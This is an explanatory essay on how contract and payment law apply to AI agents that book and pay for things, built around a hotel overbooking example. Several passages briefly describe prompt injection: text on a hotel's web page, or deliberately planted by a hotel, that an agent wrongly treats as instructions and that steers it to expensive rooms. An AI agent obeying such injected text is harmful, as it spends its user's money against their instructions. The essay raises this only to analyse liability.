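# Governing AI agents that buy, pay and deal with customers before binding rules exist

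## What AI agents do and what is meant by a gap in the law

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds and process claims. Individuals can use them for errands such as renewing an insurance policy or booking a trip. Legislatures have written almost no binding law specifically for agents, but the general law of contract, payments, consumer protection, data protection and liability still applies because it governs the people and companies that sell and use them. The difficulty is working out what that older law requires when software has picked the product, accepted the terms and paid without a person checking each step.

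### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes two layers of software that turn a model into an agent. The harness runs a loop that converts the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model as new input. It can also pause at a checkpoint until a person approves the next step. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services, and often to a memory. This definition requires the loop, so it excludes a single prompt to a model. It also excludes a fixed sequence of prompts, because the system cannot change its approach when a step fails.

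Here, "plan" is Reid and colleagues' shorthand for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. They imply nothing about understanding or intent. This matters to lawyers because contract and liability law often depend on what somebody knew or meant.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find and book a New York hotel for three nights, at up to $300 a night. The harness passes the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model first outputs a call to a search tool, and the harness runs the search and returns a page of hotels and prices. The model compares them and, a few turns later, fills in a booking form and calls the payment tool. The room it books is non-refundable and costs $450 a night, so the traveller, who had agreed to spend at most $900, faces a bill for $1,350.

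Several faults could produce that outcome. Language models tend to lose track of a task over long contexts, so the agent may have stopped applying the price limit. The traveller may have worded the limit loosely. Or the hotel's web page may have contained a prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's inputs that it wrongly treats as instructions. The traveller's card statement would look the same in each case, but a different person could have prevented each fault.

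An agent's tools limit what can go wrong. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates perception tools, which read data, and reasoning tools, which analyse it, from action tools, which change something outside the agent. An agent with only search tools could have recommended the $450 room but not bought it. The study also distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that only transfers cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as control of a web browser. Developers can permit or block a narrow tool with some confidence about the effect. A browser is harder to govern because an agent that can click through any website can also click through a checkout page, so removing its payment tool achieves little if the browser has a saved card.

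### Levels of autonomy

How much an agent does without asking depends more on its configuration than on its tools. Stein notes that the same coding agent can run through many steps from one prompt or stop for permission, depending on its settings. *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), a foresight paper from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), sets out five levels of autonomy. Four regulators coordinate their work through the DRCF: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. The paper treats the top two levels as still largely theoretical, so the tasks beside them here are hypothetical.

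| Level | What the system does | A commercial task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to the request of the moment, with no initiative, memory or outside action | Summarising a supplier's contract |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes what to do next; a person carries it out | Sorting customer-support tickets before staff take over |
| Operator | Handles a bounded task from start to finish once a person has authorised it | Submitting an expense claim |
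| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting; a person approves high-impact decisions | Spotting a conference in a calendar and arranging the trip, with sign-off on the price |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Running a firm's whole travel budget, including the choice of suppliers |

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level. That judgement will soon be out of date. Five months later, Reid and colleagues wrote that agents' capabilities had risen rapidly since late 2024 and that some agents were already dealing with unknown counterparties on the open internet.

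The agent that booked the hotel worked as an operator. If it had shown the traveller the room and waited for a click, the same model with the same tools would have been an assistant, and the traveller would have had a chance to see the price. The law firm Ashurst, in *DRCF*, a commentary on the foresight paper, concludes that the regulatory implications grow with the level of autonomy. This is a sensible way to sort risks, but the levels have no legal force. The think-tank brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Interface, 2025) proposes five levels of its own, modelled on UK law for self-driving vehicles, and would shift responsibility from the user to the developer as the user's control shrinks. Courts are free to reason this way but are not yet obliged to.

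### How widely people use agents

Many figures on the adoption of AI agents come from companies that sell them. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* is an exception. The research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with everyday bank accounts for the study in April 2026. About 16% used AI for at least one personal-finance task, mostly to summarise information or get suggestions. Of that group, 14% gave the AI ongoing access to their personal data, accounts or software, or about 2% of everyone surveyed. Some of that 2% may never have let the AI complete a transaction.

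Far more people say they would use these services than actually use them. When asked about possible services, 36% of respondents said they would definitely or probably use AI that only made recommendations, 30% said so of AI that asked permission before each action, and 20% of AI that acted on its own within pre-set goals. Answers about hypothetical products are weak evidence of what people will do, but it is believable that willingness falls as the AI acts more independently.

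On the supply side, growth has been much faster. Stein tracked public servers for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting tools to agents. The number that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Over a slightly longer period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Downloads count installations, often by developers trying something out, and about 90% of them were for software and IT work. Payment tools for agents were spreading quickly in early 2026, but few consumers had connected AI to their finances.

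### The parties and their questions

The traveller in the hotel example is the user, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. The model developer trained the language model, and the provider built the booking agent on that model and offers it to others. One company may be both. The hotel is the counterparty, a term that covers any seller, platform, customer or other agent that an agent deals with.

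A further role, that of deployer, belongs to an organisation that puts an agent to work in its own business. If the hotel answers guests' complaints through an agent, the hotel is that agent's deployer, and the guest becomes the counterparty. The traveller's plea for a refund could then pass from one agent to another with no person reading it. (The EU's AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" in its own way.)

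The DRCF refers to the "many hands problem", in which accountability splits among the companies along this chain. Model developers can build in monitoring and emergency shutdown, providers can adapt those controls to hotel bookings, and deployers can supervise the agent in daily use. Each company can help prevent a bad booking, and each usually has some of the evidence about it.

The booking raises several legal questions. Whether the contract at $450 a night binds the traveller depends on attribution (the legal step that treats an agent's act as the act of a person or company) and delegated authority (what the user permitted the agent to do and within what limits). Did the traveller authorise the card payment, and who bears the loss if not? Could the booking site have refused to deal with an agent? What did the provider have to explain beforehand about non-refundable rates, and what may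 it do with the traveller's personal details? If the agent was faulty, who owes compensation for the overspend?

The possible sources for an answer differ in how binding they are. Binding law consists of statutes, regulations, court decisions and the contract terms the parties have agreed. Regulators' guidance sets out how an authority reads the law and expects companies to behave. A company that departs from it takes a risk but does not break the law for that reason alone. A voluntary framework is guidance or a standard that no one has a legal duty to follow.

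UK instruments differ in legal force. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers, is binding. The CMA has published practical guidance on agents in consumer-facing services. In spring 2026 the ICO was preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Ashurst expects that code to carry potential evidential weight in enforcement, which would put it between guidance and law. The DRCF's foresight paper ranks below all of these because the regulators expressly declined to make it a statement of policy.

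Voluntary frameworks can affect how courts apply binding law. Interface points out that courts consider industry standards and best practice, among other things, when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A claimant in a negligence case may therefore cite a voluntary framework against a provider that ignored it.

### Three kinds of gap

AI agents rarely operate outside current law. All four DRCF regulators agree that agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". The DRCF gives the example of a large retailer whose customer assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and starts refunds. Data protection law governs what the assistant does with purchase histories. Financial regulation may apply if it recommends store credit, consumer law if its actions affect a customer's refund, and competition law if its dealings with rivals' systems amount to collusion. Regulators probably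 interpret their own remits broadly, and knowing that a regime applies does not settle who would win a dispute under it. Still, the retailer would struggle to argue that no law covers its assistant. People who speak of a gap in the law may mean any of three situations.

In some cases no rule exists. A person who loses money by acting on investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT has no formal route of complaint. The company need not handle complaints as a regulated adviser must, and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, will not take the case. Only 40% of respondents to the FCA survey knew this. Among those who already used AI for personal finance, 41% thought they had at least one protection that they did not have. The gap is not complete, because someone who loses money this way may still be able to bring an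 ordinary claim in court. More general rules can also apply where none is written for agents. The FCA has no specific requirements for AI agents, but a regulated firm that uses one must still meet the Consumer Duty.

More often, a rule exists but it is unclear whether it applies. The UK's Online Safety Act places duties on search services, and its definition of a search engine depends on whether the service searches "more than one website or database". A booking agent that compares rooms across several sites might meet that definition. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, such as fraud, or content harmful to children. According to the DRCF, whether an agent is covered depends on the facts of the case.

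Negligence law has the same problem on a larger scale. It requires reasonable care, and Interface observes that nobody has yet clearly adapted that standard to agents. If the traveller had typed "around $300", one could argue that the traveller should have written more precisely, or that the developer should have built a system that asks when an instruction is ambiguous.

In the remaining kind of gap, a rule applies but nobody can prove the facts needed to enforce it. For example, the traveller's agent might hand the booking to a second agent, run by another company, and the $300 limit might be lost on the way. A rule that makes the company at fault pay is of little use to a traveller who cannot show which company that was. The DRCF warns that responsibility is harder to establish in systems of several agents, because transparency is limited and errors cascade from one agent to the next.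 Interface adds the case of people who do not know they have dealt with an agent and so never look for the company behind it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An action log (a record of what an agent did, when, with which tools and on whose authority) could show where the traveller's limit was lost, if both companies kept one and the traveller could obtain both. A new statute on who must pay would not supply that evidence. Even with a complete log, a judge would still have to decide what "around $300" allowed.

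## Whether a purchase made by an agent binds the user

Under US and English law, the traveller whose agent booked the $450 room probably has a contract with the hotel, despite the traveller's private limit of $300 a night. Courts have for decades enforced contracts made by machines, but they have had less occasion to settle why those contracts bind the people who use the machines. Lawyers give two explanations, which can lead to different results when an AI agent oversteps its instructions.

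### How the booking becomes a contract

A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and an intention to enter into legal relations. English and American law also require each side to give something of value, here a room and a price. A hotel website's list of rooms usually counts only as an invitation to make offers. The customer makes the offer by submitting the booking form, and the hotel accepts it by sending a confirmation. In the traveller's case, an AI agent submitted the form and the hotel's reservation system confirmed it, so quite possibly no human on either side knew of the contract when it was formed.

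That is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because courts judge intention by what a reasonable person in the hotel's position would have understood from the booking, whatever the traveller privately wanted. The hotel received a name, three dates, a rate and a valid card number, but nothing about $300. A contract also doesn't require anyone to be present. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English Court of Appeal case about a car park with a ticket machine and no attendant, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner made an offer by holding the machine ready for use, and that the driver accepted it by driving up to the entrance.

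The AI agent cannot be a party to the booking. A party must be able to hold rights and owe duties, and the law gives that capacity only to human beings and to bodies with legal personality, such as companies. Software owns no money to pay for a room, and the hotel could not sue it. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws for states to adopt, takes the same view in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the words "decision" and "autonomous" so that nobody would think the software has a will.

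### Tool or representative

The simpler explanation treats the agent as a tool. Its output is the user's own act, as a letter is the act of the person who typed it, and the user is responsible for its faults. In *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had reinstated a lapsed car policy, backdated to before the customer's accident. A US federal appeals court held the insurer to the reinstatement, reasoning that a computer works only from the information and directions its programmers supply. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that US judges often follow, likewise classes programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

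The rival explanation borrows from the law on human agents, who act for somebody else, the principal. A human agent binds the principal when acting within actual authority, which is what the agent reasonably understands the principal to have permitted. The agent can also bind the principal through apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. For example, a department store that makes someone its head of purchasing cannot escape an order by telling the supplier afterwards that it exceeded a private spending cap. On this agency theory, the traveller's $300 limit caps the AI agent's actual authority, so the $450 booking binds the traveller only if apparent authority covers it.

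*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article that uses agency law to analyse AI agents, reports an apparent consensus among scholars that they cannot be agents at common law, so agency law would not apply to them directly. It also cites dissenters, one of whom argues that when a principal uses a computer just as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. The article mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom the article quotes, sees a problem with this because a principal is not responsible for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law would therefore not help in the cases where autonomous software causes the most trouble.

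A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate an outsider who relied on that authority. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so a hotel that lost its contract with the traveller would have nobody to claim against. One solution is to treat the provider, a company that can pay, as the traveller's legal agent and the software as the provider's tool, much like a travel agency that uses a booking computer. Providers have a reason to rule this out in their terms of service, because it could make them liable.

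### What the US statutes decide

In the United States, Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law-firm commentary, points to three sources of law for agents' purchases: the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and the Uniform Commercial Code. The uniform Act is a template for states to enact. UNCITRAL lists enactments in 49 states, all except New York, where the traveller's hotel is.

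Section 14 of the uniform Act covers automated transactions. Minnesota's enacted version, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as any program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each action, so the term covers both the traveller's booking agent and a vending machine.

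Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any way. In their official comments, the drafters said that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which they called a tool. They also foresaw in 1999 that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

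If New York law governs the booking, the E-SIGN Act still applies to transactions that affect interstate or foreign commerce, as most hotel bookings by out-of-town travellers do. Under the Act, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define what makes an action attributable. Neither statute lets the traveller argue that the contract fails because no human read it. In New York, the traveller could still argue that the booking was never their act because the agent had no permission to make it, and a court would have to decide that question from case law that predates language models.

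### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, is more explicit than the American statutes. It covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review what it does, whether the system is deterministic (the same input always produces the same output) or not. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, for instance in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

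The person who uses the system may not be the company that runs it. UNCITRAL lists factors for finding the person with the strongest link to an action, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The provider of the booking agent controls most of its settings, but the traveller gave the agent the task and would use the room. A court would probably attribute the purchase to the traveller, even if the traveller did not know about each step the system took. However, UNCITRAL leaves the law of agency in place and accepts that the person to whom an action is attributed may be acting for someone else, so the Model Law leaves open the possibility of treating the provider as the traveller's legal representative. It also does not affect any claim the traveller has against the provider.

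Article 8, which states may omit, softens this result. It starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. But the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article can cover programming errors and interference by third parties, so it could apply to a booking caused by prompt injection. The parties can agree to exclude it.

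No state appears to have enacted the Model Law so far. In a status overview dated 1 September 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) records enactments of eleven model laws, but not of this one. Its annual highlights for 2025 also list only enactments of other texts (UNCITRAL, 2026). UNCITRAL relies on states to report enactments, so its records may lag. The rules could also enter national law through other texts. The Commonwealth Secretariat published a Model Law on Digital Trade in 2025 that, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, includes automated contracting. In May 2026, the UNCITRAL (2026) secretariat outlined a single text that would merge the Model Law with five older ones on electronic commerce.

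### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The best-known judgment on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place many of the orders on it. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords without updating the program, so the program stopped placing orders, leaving almost no orders on the platform to exchange ether and bitcoin. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers who traded on borrowed funds had too little collateral, and automatically bought ether to close their positions.

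B2C2, a trading firm, was offering almost all the ether for sale. Its program had a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether when the platform supplied too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers' accounts paid roughly 250 times that. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the platform's rules that made completed trades irreversible.

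Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake because its customers had believed they would trade near the market price, and B2C2 knew or should have known this. But no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that, because both programs were deterministic and did only what they had been programmed to do, the relevant knowledge was that of Maxime Boonen, who had designed B2C2's program, from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. It asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and in order to exploit the mistake. The trial judge had found that he had not, and that he had meant the price as a safeguard. The majority added that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would operate, not about any term of the trades. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract.

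Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once, so Quoine could properly reverse the trades.

The majority's test is hard to apply to language models. Boonen had typed the fallback price into his program, but nobody typed $450 into the traveller's agent. The model developer trained a general-purpose model, the provider added instructions and tools, and the traveller wrote a sentence about New York. The same sentence might have produced a different booking on another day. Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that the model chooses its next step probabilistically, even though the messages it sends to other systems follow fixed formats. To the hotel, the booking therefore looks just like one made by a conventional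 program.

Suppose instead that the hotel had mistakenly listed the room at $4.50 and the agent had booked it. The agent might have written in its action log that the price was probably a typing error, but neither the traveller nor any programmer saw that entry. On the majority's approach, it is hard to identify anyone who knew of the mistake, so the hotel might have to honour the price. On Lord Mance's approach, it probably would not. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which courts would infer a user's state of mind from how the system was designed and used, but dropped it and left the matter to judges.

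### The $450 room under each theory

Under the tool theory, the actual booking binds the traveller, who used the software to book a room and got one. The agency theory usually leads to the same result. The traveller gave the agent a name and a card number to present to hotels, and a hotel that knew it was dealing with an agent could reasonably infer that the agent had permission to book. If the hotel thought the traveller was filling in the form, apparent authority is hard to apply, because the hotel had no belief about an agent. A court might then fall back on the tool theory. The two theories differ more clearly when the facts change slightly.

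| What happened | Agent as tool | Agent as representative |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel saw an ordinary booking at $450 | Binds the traveller | Probably binds, through apparent authority |
| The agent sent the $300 limit to the hotel along with the booking | Still the traveller's act, but the hotel may be unable to rely on an obvious mistake | Does not bind, because the hotel had notice of the limit |
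| The traveller asked only for a list of hotels, and the agent booked one | Probably binds, though the traveller can argue that booking was never the purpose | Binds only if the traveller's conduct gave the hotel reason to believe that the agent could book |
| The traveller learned of the price and stayed in the room anyway | Binds | Binds, because the traveller has approved the purchase after the event |

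An agent that discloses its limits to the seller would therefore protect its user better than one that keeps them private. The drawback for the seller is that its system would have to read those limits and refuse any sale that exceeds them.

### Mistake, error correction and withdrawal

A contract that binds at first may still be open to challenge. The traveller, who never meant to pay $450, would most naturally argue mistake. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a party can avoid a contract for its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake made the bargain materially worse for it and it did not take on the risk of that mistake. In addition, either enforcement must be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. English law is narrower, and generally requires that the mistake be about the terms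 and that the other side knew of the mistake.

The traveller would struggle to meet either test. A rate of $450 is unremarkable in New York, the hotel had no sign that anything was wrong, and a person who lets software spend money unsupervised has arguably accepted the risk of bad purchases. Article 8 of the Model Law would not help either, since the hotel could not have known that the traveller did not expect the booking. The traveller would have a stronger case if the agent had paid $4,500 for a standard room, and a stronger one still if the hotel had planted text on its website to steer agents towards expensive rates, because the hotel would then have caused the mistake.

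Error-correction rules probably don't protect a user whose agent makes the mistake. Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* lets an individual cancel the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must notify the other side promptly, return anything received and take no benefit from it. The drafters had in mind a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a web form. In the traveller's case, the buyer's software made the error, and the hotel's site probably displayed a page for checking the total before paying. A person would have had a chance to notice the $1,350 there, so the hotel met its obligation by showing the page, even though the agent went past it. The United Nations' 2005 convention on electronic contracts has a similar rule, also limited to input errors by a natural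 person.

Withdrawal rights work differently, because the consumer need not give a reason. A consumer in the European Union who buys online generally has 14 days to withdraw, and British law is similar. If an agent bought the wrong headphones, its user could return them without arguing about the agent's authority. But both EU and British law make an exception for accommodation booked for specific dates, since a hotel may be unable to resell a room that a guest gives up late. US federal law gives consumers no general right to cancel an online purchase. A traveller with a non-refundable booking would have to look beyond the contract with the hotel, by disputing the card payment or bringing a claim against the agent's provider.

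### The case for new rules

Those who want legislation first argue that the traveller is in a weak position. The tool theory developed for businesses that wrote or commissioned their own programs and could test them. A consumer who downloads a booking agent didn't design it and can't test it, yet bears the risk of what it does in dealings with every seller. The reasoning in *State Farm v Bockhorst* also depended on a computer following directions, which poorly describes a system that selects a room nobody specified.

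Proposals vary in how much they would change. Hacker and Holweg, writing about EU contract law, recommend a "traffic light" scheme, in which the authorisation a task needs depends on its risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI agent. A legislature could, for example, let agents make cheap, refundable bookings freely but require the user to approve a non-refundable one with a click. The European Law Institute (ELI) adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. For dealings between businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that companies could adopt without a statute, though the ELI has not yet approved them.

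A more radical proposal would make the agent a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could answer for damage they caused. An agent with that status could sign the hotel contract itself and pay from its own funds. But somebody would have to supply the funds, and a company could shield itself from creditors by contracting through an underfunded agent. Parliament abandoned the idea in 2020. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a more modest scheme, in which a registry gives each agent a legal identity tied to a responsible person or company. That person or company writes instructions in advance, and a check blocks any act that breaches them. In the traveller's case, the check would stop the $450 booking before a contract existed, and a human or a company would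 still owe the debts under any contract the agent did make.

Defenders of existing law reply that contract law already provides the rules needed. UNCITRAL made article 8 optional because many of its drafters thought a special rule on unexpected outputs was unnecessary, and possibly harmful if it disturbed domestic law. Separate rules for automated contracts would also produce different results for the same purchase depending on whether a person or a program made it. Businesses can write their own rules, as trading platforms do for reversing erroneous trades.

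The reply is convincing for ordinary purchases. The hotel could not have discovered the limit, while the provider could have put a hard price cap in the payment tool, outside the language model. If breaking a private instruction were enough to cancel a sale, every user of an agent could back out of purchases without penalty by claiming a breach, and sellers could rarely tell whether the claim was true. The defence of existing law is weaker on knowledge, because *Quoine* depends on there being a programmer who chose the price. It is also weaker for contracts that a consumer cannot undo. Requiring confirmation before non-refundable purchases would deal with the traveller's problem while placing little burden on the hotel, and it would work equally well under whichever theory of attribution a court preferred.

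## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment

Even if the contract for the $450 room binds the traveller, they may be able to recover the money by disputing the payment. Payment law caps what consumers can lose through payments they did not authorise, and banks initially bear the rest. Legislators designed these caps with stolen cards in mind, and at least in the United States, the caps help much less when an agent overspends on a card its user gave it.

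### From instruction to settlement

Suppose the traveller has saved a card with the booking agent's provider. The agent chooses the room and submits either the card details or a token, which is a substitute number that works only under set conditions, to the hotel's checkout. The hotel's payment processor sends a request for $1,350 through a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the request within seconds. If the bank approves it, the hotel receives the money later, when the banks settle.

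A bank's "authorisation" of a payment means only that the bank accepted the request, but liability depends on whether the customer authorised it. In the US, nobody usually checks whether the customer did until the customer complains. UK and EU banks generally also have to authenticate the customer during checkout.

After a complaint, the loss can pass from one party to another. The bank may refund the traveller and then take the money back from the hotel through a chargeback, a reversal of the payment under the card network's rules. The hotel may have a contract that lets it recover the money from the agent's provider.

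### The US caps and their main exclusion

Two federal regulations cover most consumer payments in the US. Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and applies to debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. Regulation Z implements the Truth in Lending Act and applies to credit cards. Under both, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised a disputed payment, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US trade group, explains. If the bank cannot prove this, the consumer's liability is capped. The table compares these caps with those in the UK and EU.

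| Payment | Most a consumer can lose if it was unauthorised |
|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer, after the loss or theft of a card or code | $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and up to $500 after that. No cap on transfers more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first one |
| US debit card or bank transfer, with nothing lost or stolen | Nothing for the first 60 days after that statement. No cap on later transfers until the consumer reports the problem |
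| US credit card | $50, or nothing if someone used only the card's details online |
| UK payment | £35, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
| EU payment | €50, with the same exceptions |

Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, gives an example. A thief takes a debit card on Monday, and its owner notices at once. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the owner tells the bank on Friday. The bank can make the owner pay $500 of the $700, provided it shows that a report by Wednesday would have stopped the larger payment. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, does not raise the limits on what the owner can owe. Card networks often go further and promise that consumers will lose nothing.

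An AI agent's payment may not count as unauthorised. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access. This exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

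Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer is "fully liable" when someone they authorised, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. The same applies to credit cards under the CFPB's commentary in *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. If the traveller had lent the card to a cousin and told him to spend no more than $900, the bank would owe nothing after a $1,350 purchase, not even the extra $450.

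Regulation E, whose text Lexaris reproduces, defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. The traveller probably still bears the loss after saving a card with the agent's provider, because the provider is an organisation and the traveller has given it a means of access. If the traveller runs the agent on a home computer instead, the bank can argue that nobody else was involved and that the traveller initiated the payment.

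Lawyers disagree about how far existing law settles who bears the loss. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law-firm briefing, regards disputes between users and banks as largely resolved in the banks' favour, and expects harder disputes between users and providers. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it "at best, unclear" how the credit card rule applies. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), Lande warns banks that they may end up paying for agents' errors, and asks whether a consumer was fraudulently induced to hand over a card if the agent then bought 260 chicken nuggets. For ordinary overspending, Goodwin has the better argument, because the commentary deals directly with people who exceed their authority, and a malfunction is not fraud unless somebody deceived the user. A traveller whose agent overspent on a hotel has also received a reservation, which a bank could call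 a benefit.

Some providers could take on bank-like duties. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers counts as a financial institution under Regulation E, even if it isn't a bank. A provider that gives users its own payment credential, rather than storing their existing cards, might therefore have to investigate their complaints.

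Businesses have weaker protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model for state law, governs their bank transfers. If a company and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss from a payment even if nobody there authorised it. A company whose agent pays invoices could lose large sums this way.

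### Consent and authentication in the UK and EU

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) have a common origin and remain similar. Under both, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must show that they did, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

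Neither law has an express exclusion, as American law does, for people who receive the card from its owner. A customer who breaks the bank's security terms deliberately or through gross negligence can still bear the whole loss. It would be hard to call a customer grossly negligent for connecting a card to an agent that the bank supports. Pasting a banking password into an unknown program carries more legal and practical risk.

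Both systems also require strong customer authentication. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. When the traveller asks for a New York hotel at up to $300 a night, there is not yet a specific hotel or final price to approve.

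Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests giving the agent a token with a time limit and a restricted scope, as evidence that the user had already authenticated. The law firm points out that no current rule explicitly covers authentication initiated by a non-human, so a bank relying on such tokens may need guidance from its regulator. It is safer for the agent to stop and ask the traveller to approve the hotel's name and the $1,350 total on a phone. Banks have a reason to insist on this step, because a customer who has not acted fraudulently bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank did not require strong authentication.

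The EU is replacing PSD2 with a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. European Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. The new rules apply only after a transition period of more than a year, so PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026. According to Parliament's announcement, a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters will count as unauthorised, and the payment provider will be liable for the full amount. That could greatly help users whose agents are hijacked, but it won't help those whose agents simply overspend.

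### Three ways the booking can go wrong

In the original example, where the agent exceeds the price limit, the traveller probably bears the whole $1,350 under the US rules. Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some consumers who merely regret a purchase to claim one of these grounds. The traveller would have a weak case, because the hotel is offering exactly the room the agent booked. If the dispute succeeded, the hotel would usually bear the loss.

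In the UK or EU, the result may depend on where the traveller set the limit. If the bank issued a token with a $900 cap and then approved $1,350, the traveller could argue convincingly that the payment lacked consent. If the limit appeared only in a chat with the agent, the bank would say it received a properly authenticated request.

UK and EU payers can also reclaim some payments made through a seller, including card payments, if their authorisation did not specify an exact amount and the charge exceeded what they could reasonably have expected. A traveller who approved "up to $900" might rely on this, but the bank would answer that the agent had approved exactly $1,350. The right applies only if the payer's and seller's payment providers are both in the UK, or both in the European Economic Area under the EU rules. It might therefore help with a room in London, but probably not with one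 in New York.

Now suppose the agent respects the price limit but misreads the request. A British traveller asks for three nights from 3/10, meaning 3 October, and the agent books from 10 March at $280 a night. The $840 goes to a real hotel and is within budget, so payment law offers almost no help in any of these places. Goodwin describes a similar case, in which an agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. That is a reasonable complaint against the provider, but a much weaker one against a bank that knew nothing about the itinerary.

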